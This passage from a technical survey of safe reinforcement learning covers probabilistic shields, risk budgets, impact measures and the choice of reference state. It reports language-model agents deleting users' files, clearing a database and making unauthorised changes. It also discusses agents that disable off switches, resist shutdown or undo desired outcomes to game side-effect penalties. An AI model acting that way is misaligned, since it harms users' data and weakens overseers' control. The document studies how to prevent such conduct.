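Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded and ordinary versions of SPIBB and DUIPI. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and estimated the baseline from the records. In three of the benchmarks, the baseline acted at random half the time.

| Benchmark | States | N∧ | Failure limit θ | Unsafe event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | 3 | 20% | Entering one of five traps |
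| Wet Chicken | 26 | 7 | 20% | Going over the waterfall |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | 3 | 20% | Falling into a hole |
| Pacman | 117,649 | 3 | 1% | Meeting one of two ghosts |

The shield raised the mean and generally the 1% CVaR on small datasets, but the unshielded versions mostly caught up on large ones. The difference was greatest in the Pacman maze, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. Some of this advantage comes from information that ordinary SPIBB doesn't use, namely which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

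In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross slippery ice with holes in it to reach a goal. With little data, the shielded policies almost never fell into a hole, but they also didn't reach the goal. The shield allows an action if the agent *could* still reach the goal safely afterwards, and an agent that wanders around a safe corner forever may satisfy this condition at every step.

A fixed limit can also permit more actions as data accumulate, because the intervals narrow. In some benchmarks, the restricted baseline performed worse on larger datasets because the newly permitted actions included risky ones that the shield had forbidden when there was less data. A limit θ chosen using small datasets may therefore be too loose for larger ones.

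Galesloot and colleagues judged safety from the returns. Only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average return must sometimes enter them. But a policy can enter unsafe states and still have a positive average return. If the goal is worth 1 and a hole −1, a policy that falls into a hole in 10% of runs and otherwise reaches the goal averages 0.8 before discounting.

### What the two guarantees cover

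The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed action leaves at least a 1 − θ chance of reaching a target safely if the system takes the safest available actions from then on. The performance guarantee is the usual one for SPIBB, except that it compares the new policy with the restricted baseline.

The restricted baseline can perform worse than the original. Suppose the sliding scale performs at −1.0, and without its largest doses it performs at −1.3 because some patients' glucose stays high for longer. A new policy at −1.1 improves on the restricted baseline but not on current practice. The hospital may accept this loss for safety, but it cannot describe the result as an improvement on the sliding scale. It may also be impossible to test the new policy against the original with HCPI, because Step 4 gives every allowed action a share of the forbidden probability,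 including actions the clinicians never took, which importance weighting cannot evaluate.

The choice of target also affects the safety guarantee. In Wet Chicken, the target is the row of cells next to the waterfall, so the requirement stops applying when the boat arrives there, even though the boat must still avoid going over. For a continuing task, a requirement to avoid unsafe states at all times would be more suitable, and the method can use one.

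The list of possible transitions has to be complete. If a drug interaction can cause a dangerous low but the list omits that transition, the model gives it a probability of exactly zero. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that more records don't fully solve this problem, because a transition missing from the records may just be rare. They therefore offer an alternative assumption, that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and an action has always led to the same next state, it takes 826 records of that action to rule out any other next state at the δ_T used above.

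They also use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are much narrower for rare events than those from Hoeffding's inequality. After 200 visits without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure probability, and the Clopper-Pearson interval gives 4%. A shield with a 10% limit could therefore block the action using the first bound but allow it using the second.

Finally, the theorem assumes that every state has at least one action below the limit θ. In states without one, Galesloot and colleagues allow the safest action and any others within a small margin κ of it. For example, if θ is 20%, κ is 5 percentage points and the safest action has a worst-case failure probability of 35%, the shield allows actions up to 40%. An early design, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), compared actions with the safest one in every state. *Towards Responsible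 AI* (2025) shows that relative limits can be very permissive. If the safest action avoids harm with probability 0.75, a relative threshold of 0.6 allows actions that avoid it with probability only 0.45.

The κ rule can end up applying to most decisions. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the same kind of shield while an agent collects data. At first, nearly every action looked unsafe under the worst case, so the κ rule applied almost everywhere. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, it continued to apply often, and the final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early on and visited it often, which narrowed the intervals there and made the route look safer than alternatives with less data. The shield then kept the agent on that route.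 The same could happen with hospital records, because clinicians' usual treatments have the most data.

### Small risks that add up

Even if every state has a safe enough action, a policy can exceed the limit by taking many small risks. Suppose a delivery robot can earn extra reward by crossing a busy road and coming back, with a 10% chance of a crash on each trip. With a 20% limit, the shield allows the trip because the robot could avoid any further risk afterwards. After a successful trip the robot is back in the same state, so the shield allows the next trip too. The probability of a crash within ten trips is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

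Galesloot and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk to keep the calculation manageable. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues show why this matters, using a task with three steps. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk, and each of the first two offers an optional action with a 10% risk. Taking one option gives a total risk of 19%, and taking both gives 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, the second option is acceptable only if the agent declined the first, so a shield that uses only the current state cannot correctly determine whether to allow it.

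Heck and colleagues also tested a shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest action. In a power-management task, a device had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. Without a shield, a reward-seeking policy failed in 47.9% of runs. The shield allowed all of the policy's actions, so the failure rate stayed the same despite a limit of 1%. This result depends on the shield's own parameter, which they describe as hard to tune. One of their new shields, which takes the history into account, held the failure rate to 1.0% and still allowed 79% of the policy's actions.

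Heck and colleagues prove that, even with memory, no shield of their type can both keep every policy within a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and leave all safe policies unchanged. In their example, the agent enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a harmless action and a fatal one that always ends in failure, and the risk limit is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the first state, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the second. The shield therefore has to choose in advance in which state to allow the fatal action, and either choice blocks some safe policy.

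A short look-ahead can also miss risks that add up over many steps. Brorholt and colleagues tested a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carried a risk of slipping at each of 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of episodes, despite the 5% limit. With 100 steps, it took the safe road and never failed. Galesloot and colleagues' shield has no such cutoff, but it would still allow the robot's repeated trips.

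### Keeping a budget for risk

One remedy is to split the permitted risk among the steps, as Goodall and Belardinelli do. If the total is 20% over ten trips, an even split allows 2% per trip, which is too little for the robot ever to cross the road.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead track how much of the permitted risk remains. Before each action, the policy assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and an unsafe state counts as 1. The robot starts with a budget of 0.2. If y is the budget after a successful first trip, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × y = 0.2, so y is 0.111. A successful second trip reduces it to 0.012. This is too little to guarantee a third trip, but the robot may make one with a probability of about 12%, which brings its total crash risk to exactly 20%.

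This shield keeps every policy within the limit and, apart from small errors in the computed risks, permits the best return that a safe policy can achieve in the interval model. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the policy must assign the budgets before it observes the next state. In the two-state example, the policy can give a budget of 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, which commits it to the harmless action there.

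In tests on variants of three simulated tasks, the budget shields met their safety limits. With few samples, their returns were low, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield. A shield built by treating the estimated probabilities as exact often had higher returns but frequently broke the limit on small and medium datasets. Each evaluation used 15 episodes for each of three training runs, so even zero failures would not rule out a failure rate of about 6%. The tests also used a simulator to sample every action in every state, which a hospital cannot do.

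A hospital that uses Galesloot and colleagues' method can at least check the finished policy before adopting it. It can use the same interval model to compute the worst-case failure probability for the actions the policy will take, instead of assuming the safest ones. This needs no new records, because the result is valid for every policy if the intervals contain the true probabilities. For a robot that makes ten trips, the check would show a risk of at least 65%. It would also reject a Frozen Lake policy that stays out of the holes but never reaches the goal.

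## Penalising side effects relative to a reference state

Galesloot and colleagues' shield requires a list of unsafe states, and a designer can list only the dangers they think of. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with two vases in the way. It earns 50 for arriving and loses 1 per step. The straight route takes 6 steps and breaks both vases, a slight detour takes 8 and breaks one, and the route around both takes 10. The returns are 44, 42 and 40, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks both vases. The reward describes the box task correctly but leaves out the vases and everything else in the room.

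The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the same problem would come up again with the carpet and the power cables. Impact measures penalise change in general instead. In the common form, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out, the system receives at each step

r(s,a) − λ · d(s′, s_ref).

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state the action leads to, s_ref is the reference state, d measures how far s′ deviates from s_ref, and λ is the weight of the penalty. In this section, the reference state is the room as it would be if the robot did nothing, although other choices create different incentives.

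Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible changes would forbid it however much the user wanted one. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few steps doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

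### Three measures of deviation

Two of the main measures use the *reachability* of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[ γ_r^N ],

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, γ_r is a discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies. If y is 10 steps away and γ_r is 0.99, the reachability is about 0.90. If the system can never get to y, it is 0. With γ_r = 1, only irreversible changes reduce it.

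*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get back to the reference state:

d = 1 − R(s′; s_ref).

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every state x in the set of states S and averages the losses in reachability:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s_ref; x) − R(s′; x), 0 ).

*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed it on the grounds that a system that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has managed to specify it. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the deviation for n goals is

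d = (1/n) · Σ | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅) |,

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step and Q_i(s,a) is the best expected return on goal i after taking action a in state s.

All three can be applied to the vases by setting γ_r to 1 and tracking only which vases are intact, which gives four states. The robot can reach all four from the reference state, where both vases are intact. It can reach two after breaking one vase, and only one after breaking both. For attainable utility, the example uses four goals, each worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it. One goal needs the first vase, another needs the second, and the other two need neither.

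| Route | Task return | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around both vases | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Through one vase | 42 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Through both vases | 44 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

If the designer subtracts the penalty once, on arrival, a weight of λ = 10 makes the robot go around both vases under any of the three measures. The measures lead to different choices when a cupboard blocks that route and the robot has to break at least one vase. Under unreachability, breaking one vase scores 42 − λ and breaking both scores 44 − λ, so the robot breaks both whatever the weight. With λ = 10, the corresponding scores are 37 and 36.5 under relative reachability, and 39.5 and 39 under attainable utility, so the robot breaks only one vase under either measure.

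Krakovna and colleagues found the same failure in an experiment on a small grid. An agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good, or to the side, which took a slightly longer path. Even the longer path made the exact starting state unreachable, because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the wrong side of it. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each measure. The agent still pushed the box into the corner with the unreachability measure, but took the longer path with relative reachability and attainable utility.

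Relative reachability has a milder version of this problem. Breaking k vases makes a share 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the states unreachable, so the first vase adds 0.5 to the deviation and the tenth adds only 0.001. The penalty weight would have to exceed 2,048 to make a two-step detour worthwhile for the tenth vase. Attainable utility with one goal per vase penalises each breakage equally, but someone has to choose the goals, and if none of them needs a vase, the vases are unprotected. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would also require someone to decide what matters.

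### Counting gains as well as losses

Attainable utility also penalises new abilities, because it uses the absolute difference. Suppose one of the goals that need no vase is to fetch a tool from a storeroom whose door is about to lock for good. The goal becomes impossible if the robot does nothing but stays possible if it wedges the door open, so wedging the door open gives a deviation of |1 − 0|/4 = 0.25. That is the same penalty as for breaking a vase, although the robot has done no damage. A version that counts only losses would give no penalty.

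Penalising gains as well as losses can deter an agent from disabling its off switch. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent could disable a switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Being switched off removes nearly all of an agent's options, so disabling the switch is a gain compared with doing nothing. With inaction as the reference, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses in reachability or attainable utility, and left it alone when the penalty counted gains too. The researchers add that counting gains can get in the way of desirable changes.

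The penalty also has a loophole, which Naiff and Goel (2023) describe in their review, *Low-impact agency*. The penalty covers only what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent may gain a lot of influence with little penalty by building a second agent that acts independently.

### The SafeLife test

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test environment in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each grid cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Green patterns are fragile and do not affect the reward, so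 they serve the same purpose as the vases.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility there in 2020. The earlier work had used many randomly generated goals, but with billions of states, an agent would have needed far too much experience to learn how well it could pursue them. The researchers therefore generated a single goal that was easier to learn:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number.
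2. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different situations.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the real task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The measure of side effects was how far the green cells were, at the end of an episode, from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares attainable utility with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

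| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easy | Higher | 28% |
| Removing cells, easy | About the same | About 75% |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Creating cells, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting grid, led to fewer side effects than the attainable utility penalty on two of the three tasks without random cells. But the agent earned less reward on all three, and it usually earned none on the task with random cells.

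The size of the reduction is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same default settings, side effects were just over half of PPO's instead of 28%, and Turner and colleagues note that results varied with the randomly generated levels. They tested the agents mainly on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised them because more goals had helped in small worlds. With a final weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

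### Side effects of language-model agents

Unwanted changes have since become a practical problem. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access to their computers. It wiped the user's home directory while trying to redirect a temporary folder. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes another case, in which the model ran tests that cleared a database. OpenAI has reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely to take such destructive actions.

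Companies can address side effects without a numerical penalty. In the Model Spec, its written rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) write in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that research on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects instead of penalising them. Penalties in the original style still appear in small-scale work. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ estimates whether the agent can reverse its action, but the method stores a separate value for every state and action.

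The closest descendant of attainable utility for language models comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each action the main model is considering and also score a cautious default action. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, so nobody has to compute how well the system could pursue other goals. The weight also changes during use:

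λ_next = λ + η · (loss − α),

where α is the target rate of violations and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and each step without one lowers it by 0.005.

One test used a text adventure in which the player can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. The default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, as counted by a language model. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

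| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

Violation rates also followed the targets in a coding test. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after T steps is at most

α + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the default always wins. If λ̄ is 2, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the bound after 100 steps with a 5% target is 26%, and it takes 2,100 steps to come within a point of the target. The theorem assumes that the default is harmless and that the system learns of each loss after it happens. As long as no violations occur, the weight keeps falling, so the method is unsuitable for harms that must never happen even once. Overman and Bayati themselves say that it is a poor fit for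 very rare catastrophes.

Another approach is to penalise specific actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on command-line tasks and subtracted points for listed destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The success rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.2% without the penalty, a difference within the variation between runs. When they removed the task reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run, because the safest policy is to do nothing. Their method needs no reference state, but somebody has to write the list of bad actions, a task that impact measures were meant to avoid.

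For an office assistant, comparing with inaction also fails to separate an email the user asked for from one nobody asked for, because an assistant that does nothing sends neither. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore compares each change with a list of what the user has authorised. In tests of 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, 15.2% of runs made an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from guessing when a request was ambiguous. On clear requests, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

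### Why a penalty is not a certificate

A system that maximises the total will do damage whenever the extra task reward exceeds the penalty, so the penalty's weight has to be large enough to prevent this in every case. Overman and Bayati show that a weight of B/κ rules out all harmful actions if no action can gain more than B over the default and every harmful action has a deviation of at least κ. In the vase example, if standing still earns 0, then B is 44 and κ is 0.25 under attainable utility, so the weight would have to be 176. At that weight, wedging the storeroom door open would also carry a penalty of 44. The designer must also know κ in advance, which means knowing that the measure registers every harm.

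The weight has no natural unit either. If the designer multiplies the task rewards by 10, a weight of 10 no longer protects the vases. Adding four goals that need neither vase has a similar effect, because each broken vase then adds only 1/8 to the deviation. Going through both vases then scores 44 − 10 × 2/8 = 41.5, which beats the 40 for going around them. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection to fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a weight that left half of a neural network's parameters in use.

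They also show that sometimes no weight gives the intended result. Suppose a robot has to make space in a room. It can do nothing, move the chairs for a reward of 4 and a deviation of 0.25, or knock down a wall for a reward of 10 and a deviation of 0.5. Moving the chairs beats doing nothing only if the weight λ is below 16, and beats knocking down the wall only if λ is above 24. So as λ rises, the robot goes straight from knocking down the wall to doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect a similar jump in environments where even ordinary movements have large, unpredictable effects.

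A hard limit on deviation solves this problem. With a limit of 0.25, the robot moves the chairs but won't knock down the wall, however large the reward. As with the cost budgets described earlier, a limit on the *average* would be too weak, because the robot could then knock down the wall half the time. A hard limit also lets the designer certify that the room will end up within 0.25 of the reference state, provided the prediction of the robot's effects is correct. The certificate covers only changes that the measure detects, though, and a result close to the reference state isn't necessarily better than doing nothing.

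The limit can also apply to the loss of task performance. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts its own method, which gives priority to the constraint on harm, with an earlier one that reduces side effects only within an allowed loss of task performance. If the box-carrying robot may give up 2 points of its best return, it takes the 42-point route and breaks one vase. It needs an allowance of 4 points to keep both vases intact.

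Hard limits bring back the omelette problem, because some useful actions are irreversible. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on language-model agents that handle customer requests. Their system gives each proposed action a reversibility score from 0 to 1, based on a hand-written table of which actions undo which, and blocks any action that scores below 0.80. Sending something outside the system scores 0. On airline tasks, the average task score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.35 to 0.46, while the score of a stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task area. Kang and colleagues point out that task scores don't directly measure how much harm the limit prevented.

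## Choosing the reference state: the start, inaction, or one step of inaction

So far, the vases have stood in a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it. In such a room, the state at the start is the same as the state after doing nothing. The two differ once people, machines or the wind also change things, so the designer has to choose what to compare with. Krakovna and colleagues describe three choices:

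- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction since the start* gives the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- *One-step inaction* gives the state the world would be in now if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing for one step.

The state at time t is s_t^(k) if the agent acts until time k and then does nothing. The three reference states are s₀ (the start), s_t^(0) (inaction) and s_t^(t−1) (one step of inaction).

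In one of their test tasks, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless a robot takes it off the belt. The robot earns a reward for doing so. Suppose the vase would break at time 3, but the robot takes it off in the first step and then stands still. The penalty at each time depends on the difference between the top row and the row for the chosen reference.

| Where the vase is | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
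|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | On the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt |
| Starting state | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt |
| Inaction since the start | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt | Broken |
| One-step inaction | – | On the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt |

One-step inaction differs from what actually happens only at time 1, because each comparison branches off from the state the robot has just left.

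### What each choice rewards

Using the starting state as the reference gives the agent a reason to stop changes that other people cause. In another of the test tasks, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Nobody can bring the sushi back, so the world stays different from how it started. A robot can reduce its penalty by taking the dish away before it reaches the customer. Researchers call this *interference*.

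Inaction since the start removes this reason, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the robot had done nothing. But it creates a problem with the vase, which would have broken. Suppose the robot earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt and loses 1 point for every step in which the world differs from the reference. Over 20 steps, it gets 30 if it leaves the vase in safety. If it puts the vase back on the belt to break, so that the world differs from the reference for only five steps, it gets 45. This is called *offsetting*. (The starting state can have the same effect in other tasks. A robot that earns a single reward for moving a box may have a reason to move it back.)

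With one-step inaction, the robot is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and putting it back would add another penalty. However, the simple version misses delayed damage. If a robot puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing in that last step, so the robot is never penalized for the breakage.

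The usual remedy is to simulate the consequences. From both the actual state and the reference state, a model predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and the penalty compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state, such as how easily the agent can reach some goal from it, with

(1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ V(s_k),

where s_k is the simulated state k steps later. If the vase breaks after k steps, the loss counts for γᵏ of its full size. With γ = 0.95, that is 60% for a vase that breaks after 10 steps and 0.6% for one that breaks after 100. Comparing the futures at a single later step is simpler but misses any damage after that step.

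Even with simulation, one-step inaction gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Suppose the agent earns 20 points for reaching the shop and loses 1 for closing the door, and the penalty for a broken vase is 5. With inaction since the start as the baseline, the agent gets 15 for leaving the door open and 19 for closing it.

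With one-step inaction, the agent loses the 5 points as soon as it opens the door, because the simulation predicts that the vase will break. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The agent gets 15 points if it walks on and 14 if it closes the door. If the measure also penalises gains, the agent loses another 5 points for saving the vase, so it gets only 9 if it closes the door.

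| Reference state | Reason to stop changes others cause? | Reason to undo the good it did? | Reason to clean up? | Penalty for delayed damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | In some tasks | Yes | When it happens |
| Inaction since the start | No | Yes | Yes | When it happens |
| One-step inaction, no simulation | No | No | No | None |
| One-step inaction, with simulation | No | No | No | Once, when the agent sets it in motion |

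### Two kinds of undoing

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. But the agent opened the door only to get to the shop, while keeping the vase safe was the purpose of the task. None of the three reference states contains this information.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend using inaction since the start as the baseline and designing the task reward to prevent the bad kind of undoing, such as putting the vase back on the belt. The designer would reward the robot for every step in which the vase is safe, instead of only once. At 2.5 points per step, keeping the vase off the belt for 20 steps gives the robot 50 − 20 = 30 points, while putting it back after five gives 12.5 − 5 = 7.5.

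Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore later side effects. Many tasks have no finished state that a designer could reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), posted under Krakovna's forum username, suggests restarting the inaction branch each time the agent earns a reward, in tasks where rewards are few. Once the robot has earned its reward for taking the vase off the belt, the vase is also off the belt in the new reference, so the robot has nothing to undo. An agent going to the shop earns no reward until it arrives, so the branch does not restart on the way and the agent still has a reason to close the door. The method still needs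 a simulation at each restart and at the end to catch damage that has not happened yet.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model of the task. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal and could undo everything else. Lindner and colleagues don't know how to extend this to tasks without a goal state. Naiff and Goel would allow undoing only within a limited time, because people may have made plans around older changes. Removing a footbridge a year after a robot built it could do far more harm than removing it the same day.

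### The gridworld comparison

In a revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested the three reference states with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They used the sushi task, the vase task and the task where an agent may push a box into a corner. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without exploration, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. They always combined one-step inaction with simulation, and used an exact model to determine the results of doing nothing.

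| Reference state | Deviation measure | Leaves the sushi alone? | Keeps the vase safe? | Keeps the box out of the corner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, attainable utility | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction since the start | Unreachability | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Inaction since the start | Relative reachability | Yes | Only without discounting and counting only losses | Yes |
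| Inaction since the start | Attainable utility | Yes | Sometimes, counting only losses | Yes |
| One-step inaction | Unreachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-step inaction | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tuning the penalty weight couldn't prevent interference or offsetting. The robot can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi, so even a tiny penalty determines which it does. Similarly, a robot that has earned its reward for the vase can only gain by lowering its penalty.

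Some combinations passed only because the measure hid a fault in the reference state. Without discounting, relative reachability that counts only losses gives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because the robot could always put it back, so there is nothing to undo. Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state as the reference because the agent couldn't return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. DeepMind Safety Research's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes this as avoiding interference "for the wrong reason". The damage to the box comes from the measure, and no choice of reference state prevents it.

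In the off-switch test, every penalty based on the starting state led the agent to leave the switch alone. According to DeepMind Safety Research, a separate set of experiments on attainable utility got a different result on this point, though its other results were similar. In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner explains that comparing with the current state could make an agent resist being switched off, because the agent is running now and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a very large change.

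One-step inaction passed all three tests in the table with two of the measures, but none of these tests included a harmful effect that the agent needed to undo. A task like the one with the front door would have shown the weakness of one-step inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still adopts it because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise doing nothing.

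### A car that leaves the wheel alone

Suppose a system takes over from a human driver just before a bend. Doing nothing means leaving the wheel alone, and the car goes off the road. With inaction since the start, the reference state for the rest of the journey is a wrecked car. The table shows the deviation for three outcomes, using invented scores for how many options each leaves open.

| Outcome | Options left | Compared with a wreck, counting only losses | Compared with a wreck, counting gains too | Compared with a car still in its lane |
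|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car rounds the bend | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| It rounds the bend but spills the passenger's coffee | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| It crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the penalty counts only losses, it has no effect, because no outcome is worse than the wreck. If it also counts gains, crashing has the lowest penalty, and even spilling the coffee reduces the penalty.

One-step inaction with simulation has a similar problem. In both simulated futures, nobody touches the wheel again, so the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car would then get no penalty for spilling coffee. Lindner and colleagues compare this kind of simulation to letting an agent jump without letting it prepare to land, and suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action. Leaving out the simulation would restore the penalty for the coffee, since the car is still on the road a fraction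 of a second later in either case. But the system would then get no penalty for an action that causes a crash later.

If the car is parked when the system starts, inaction since the start works better, because the reference is a parked car. One-step inaction still fails. In an example from Vika, a car accelerates along a straight road and then keeps its speed unless the system acts. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The simulation predicts the collision when the car accelerates, and the system is penalized for it then. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it adds no further penalty, while braking probably would.

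### What could replace inaction

An obvious replacement is a lane-keeping policy, which makes the reference a car that follows the road. This fixes the coffee example, but a policy that only keeps to its lane would also hit the pedestrian. Engineers would have to add braking, then rules for junctions and merging, until they had built a complete safe driver. Lindner and colleagues say that designing a safe default from expert knowledge takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. Engineers who have such a driver could also use it directly as a fallback controller.

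Using a human's usual conduct as the baseline takes less design work. In the same discussion, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and using it instead of inaction. The penalised system would then start from this policy and improve on it, much as safe policy improvement starts from the clinicians' dosing. The designer needs records of normal conduct and has to assume that this conduct is acceptable. If drivers usually speed past a school, a system that does the same receives no penalty.

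Designers could also compare with a world that doesn't contain the system. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a system's performance detrimental if it is worse than what would happen with no agent deployed. People carry on with their activities in that world, so a human would be driving the car. But Marklund and colleagues judge outcomes by the designer's true preferences, which impact measures are meant to do without. Using their reference state in an impact measure would still require predicting how people would have managed without the system.

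The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues changes what the agent earns, but still needs a default policy. The agent receives a bonus for staying able to do future tasks, each of which consists of reaching a randomly chosen state. Without a reference, the bonus causes interference, because the agent can keep more tasks possible by taking the sushi. The paper therefore imagines a second agent that starts from the reference state, which here is the state after following the default policy since the start. A future task pays only when both agents have reached its goal. If this takes n steps from the actual state and n′ from the reference state, the bonus for the task is

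γ^max(n, n′).

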